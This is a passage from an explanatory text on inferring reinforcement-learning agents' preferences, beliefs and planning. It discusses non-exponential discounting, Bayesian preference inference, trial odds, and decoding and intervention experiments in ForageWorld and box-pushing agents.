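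A further problem is that agents that don't discount at a constant rate can change their preferences partway through a plan. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of an agent that can buy a gym membership (reward −1), then exercise (−16) and then enjoy the benefits (30). It discounts hyperbolically, with weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3. At the start, the full plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so the agent prefers it to going home for 0. Once it has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so it now prefers to go home.

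The agent's behavior depends on how it handles this reversal. A "resolute" agent keeps to its first plan and exercises. A "naive" agent buys the membership and then goes home. A "sophisticated" agent foresees that it won't exercise and never buys. The naive agent gives up 1 for a later benefit that it never collects. An observer who assumed a constant discount factor would have to attribute this to noise or a liking for memberships.

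Skalse and Abate prove that an observer with unlimited data on such an agent in one environment generally can't determine its reward well enough to predict what an agent with the same reward but different discounting would do. This holds even if the observer knows the discount function, the noise and the effects of every action. The proof covers nearly all tasks of limited length, provided the two agents give different weights to reward one step away. It is consistent with Cao and colleagues' result, which requires a second discount factor or a second environment.

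### Inferring beliefs as well

An agent may also give up reward because it is mistaken about the world. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) jointly inferred what an agent values, what it initially believes, whether and how steeply it discounts future rewards, whether it foresees its own changes of mind, and how noisy its choices are. They started with a range of possible values for each and used Bayes' rule to calculate how probable every combination was given the agent's actions.

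Their agents walk through a small grid to a restaurant. One takes a long route to a vegetarian café instead of a shorter one past a doughnut shop. It may be avoiding temptation or choosing at random. If a noodle shop on the longer route is closed, the agent may also have set out for noodles without knowing this. The method weighs all these explanations, so it doesn't have to treat the detour as a mistake.

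In another example, an agent chose doughnuts twice and the café once. The method gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café, because the agent may have given in to temptation when it passed close to the doughnuts. The result from a model that did not allow preferences to change was that the agent preferred doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same choices, 54 per cent favoured the café, which is too close to an even split to support either answer. The 0.59 depended on the starting assumptions, and rose when Evans and colleagues gave high noise a lower prior probability.

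The same approach would suit a reward-sacrifice test, although the experimenter would have to add risk aversion and a liking for entropy to the list. The list has to be restricted somehow, because an agent that always picks the best option for one reward behaves exactly like an agent that always picks the worst option for the opposite reward. Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that observation can't settle the reward of an agent whose rationality is unknown, even if we prefer the simplest explanation.

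### When more trials help

A trial helps distinguish rival models only to the extent that they assign different probabilities to the possible choices. Suppose that in a task with unknown payoffs, an investor and an information-seeker would each make the sacrifice 80 per cent of the time. A sacrifice is then as likely under one model as under the other, and so is a refusal. After 1,000 trials with 800 sacrifices, the experimenter can rule out an agent that chooses by coin toss, but the odds between investment and information-seeking are unchanged.

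Now suppose the experimenter discloses the payoffs, and the predicted chance of a sacrifice becomes 80 per cent for the investor and 5 per cent for the information-seeker. Each sacrifice multiplies the odds favouring the investment explanation by 0.80/0.05 = 16. Each refusal multiplies them by 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21. If the two explanations seemed equally likely beforehand, five independent trials give the following odds.

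| Sacrifices in five trials | Odds of investment to information-seeking |
|---|---|
| 5 | about 1,050,000 to 1 |
| 4 | about 13,800 to 1 |
| 3 | about 180 to 1 |
| 2 | about 2.4 to 1 |
| 1 | 1 to 32 |
| 0 | 1 to about 2,400 |

Five trials are usually enough to tell an investor from an information-seeker. In five trials, an investor would make at least three sacrifices 94 per cent of the time, and an information-seeker would make at most one sacrifice 98 per cent of the time.

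These odds depend on the 5 per cent prediction being accurate. If a habit of exploring would lead the agent to make the sacrifice 60 per cent of the time even after disclosure, each sacrifice multiplies the odds by only 1.33. The experimenter would then typically need about 50 trials to reach odds of 100 to 1 for a true investor, compared with two or three under the original prediction. An experimenter who chose the prediction after seeing the results could make either model fit, so the prediction should come from earlier data or a separate group of agents.

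The comparison also ranks only the models that the experimenter includes. If an agent planted 80 per cent of the time out of habit, the odds in this table would overwhelmingly favour classing it as an investor, unless the comparison also included a model of habit.

### Planning in ForageWorld

Measurements from inside the agent can add evidence that its choices don't provide. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) combines both kinds of evidence in ForageWorld, a simulated arena of 96 by 96 squares. An agent sees only the 9 by 11 squares around it. It has to find food and water, sleep and avoid predators, and it earns reward for keeping its health and supplies above half. Eating depletes the food patches, so the agent has to leave them and come back later.

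The researchers trained recurrent networks, which have a memory, using PPO and a discount factor of 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away kept 37 per cent of its weight. The agents were "model-free", meaning that the researchers gave them no separate component for predicting what the world will do. The researchers did, however, also train them to report their position relative to where they started.

In a new arena, the agents first made widening loops out from the start and back, and later travelled more directly between patches they had already found. In a later account under the same title, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) write that they had not expected this orderly exploration, because the objective gave no incentive to explore beyond the need to survive. Training did include a small entropy bonus, but it applied only to the current step, so it gave the agents no reason to explore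 in loops.

The researchers fitted a regression to 7,978 decisions by five agents to study what drew the agents back to a patch. The agents favoured patches they had visited recently and patches where they had seen more cows, their source of food, and they tended to avoid patches where they had met predators. They also slightly preferred patches where their estimates of position had been poor. They may have gone there partly to reduce their uncertainty, so a single trip could provide both food and information. But a regression shows only which features are correlated with a choice, and those patches may have differed in other ways.

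The researchers then trained a linear decoder to predict the agent's past and future positions from the 512 numbers in its memory. It did better than chance up to 50 to 100 steps away in either direction. They interpret the successful predictions of future positions as evidence of planning, and point out that behaviour alone hardly distinguishes an agent that plans its route from one that decides step by step or follows a simple rule.

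Accurately forecasting an agent's position is only limited evidence that the agent plans. If an agent always walks back to the start when it is hungry, a decoder could work out its future position from its present position and hunger. The chance level was based on the agents' average movement, so above-chance accuracy doesn't rule this out.

The forecasts also depended on the additional training task. When the researchers removed it, the decoder's accuracy fell to chance, but the agents moved in much the same way. They did worse in large arenas and about as well in small ones. Either the agents could forage without the forecast, or they stored it in a form that a linear decoder can't recover.

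### A forecast that does not drive the choice

An experimenter who wants to know whether an agent uses a forecast has to change the forecast and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* does this for the box-pushing agent described in the previous section. The researchers first decoded, for each square of the board, whether the agent would push a box off it and in which direction. They then saw these predictions join into routes from boxes to targets, and saw the agent abandon routes that would not work. Finally, they altered the predictions inside the network and could steer the agent into forming and carrying out a different plan, a step that ForageWorld's decoding lacks.

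The distinction matters especially for forecasts of reward. PPO trains one part of the network to choose actions and another to estimate the discounted reward still to come. In the ForageWorld agents, both parts read the same memory, so the memory has to carry information about later reward whether or not the part that chooses actions uses it.

Suppose a planting agent's memory holds two numbers, a forecast of the tree's reward and a signal that planting is available. The agent's value estimate uses the forecast, while its choice depends only on the signal. A decoder would recover the forecast perfectly, and the forecast would be high whenever the agent planted. But setting the forecast to zero would leave the planting rate unchanged, because the agent plants out of habit. A forecast can also result from the choice, as when an agent that is already going to plant predicts what will happen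 next.

Changing the forecast can also mislead if it changes something else at the same time, as may have happened when researchers steered Qwen3-4B towards long-term answers. The sham condition in the planting test provides a check. Raising the forecast of the later payment should make an investor plant more in the real condition and have no effect in the sham condition. If planting rises equally in both, the experimenter has probably found a signal for planting rather than a forecast that the agent acts on.
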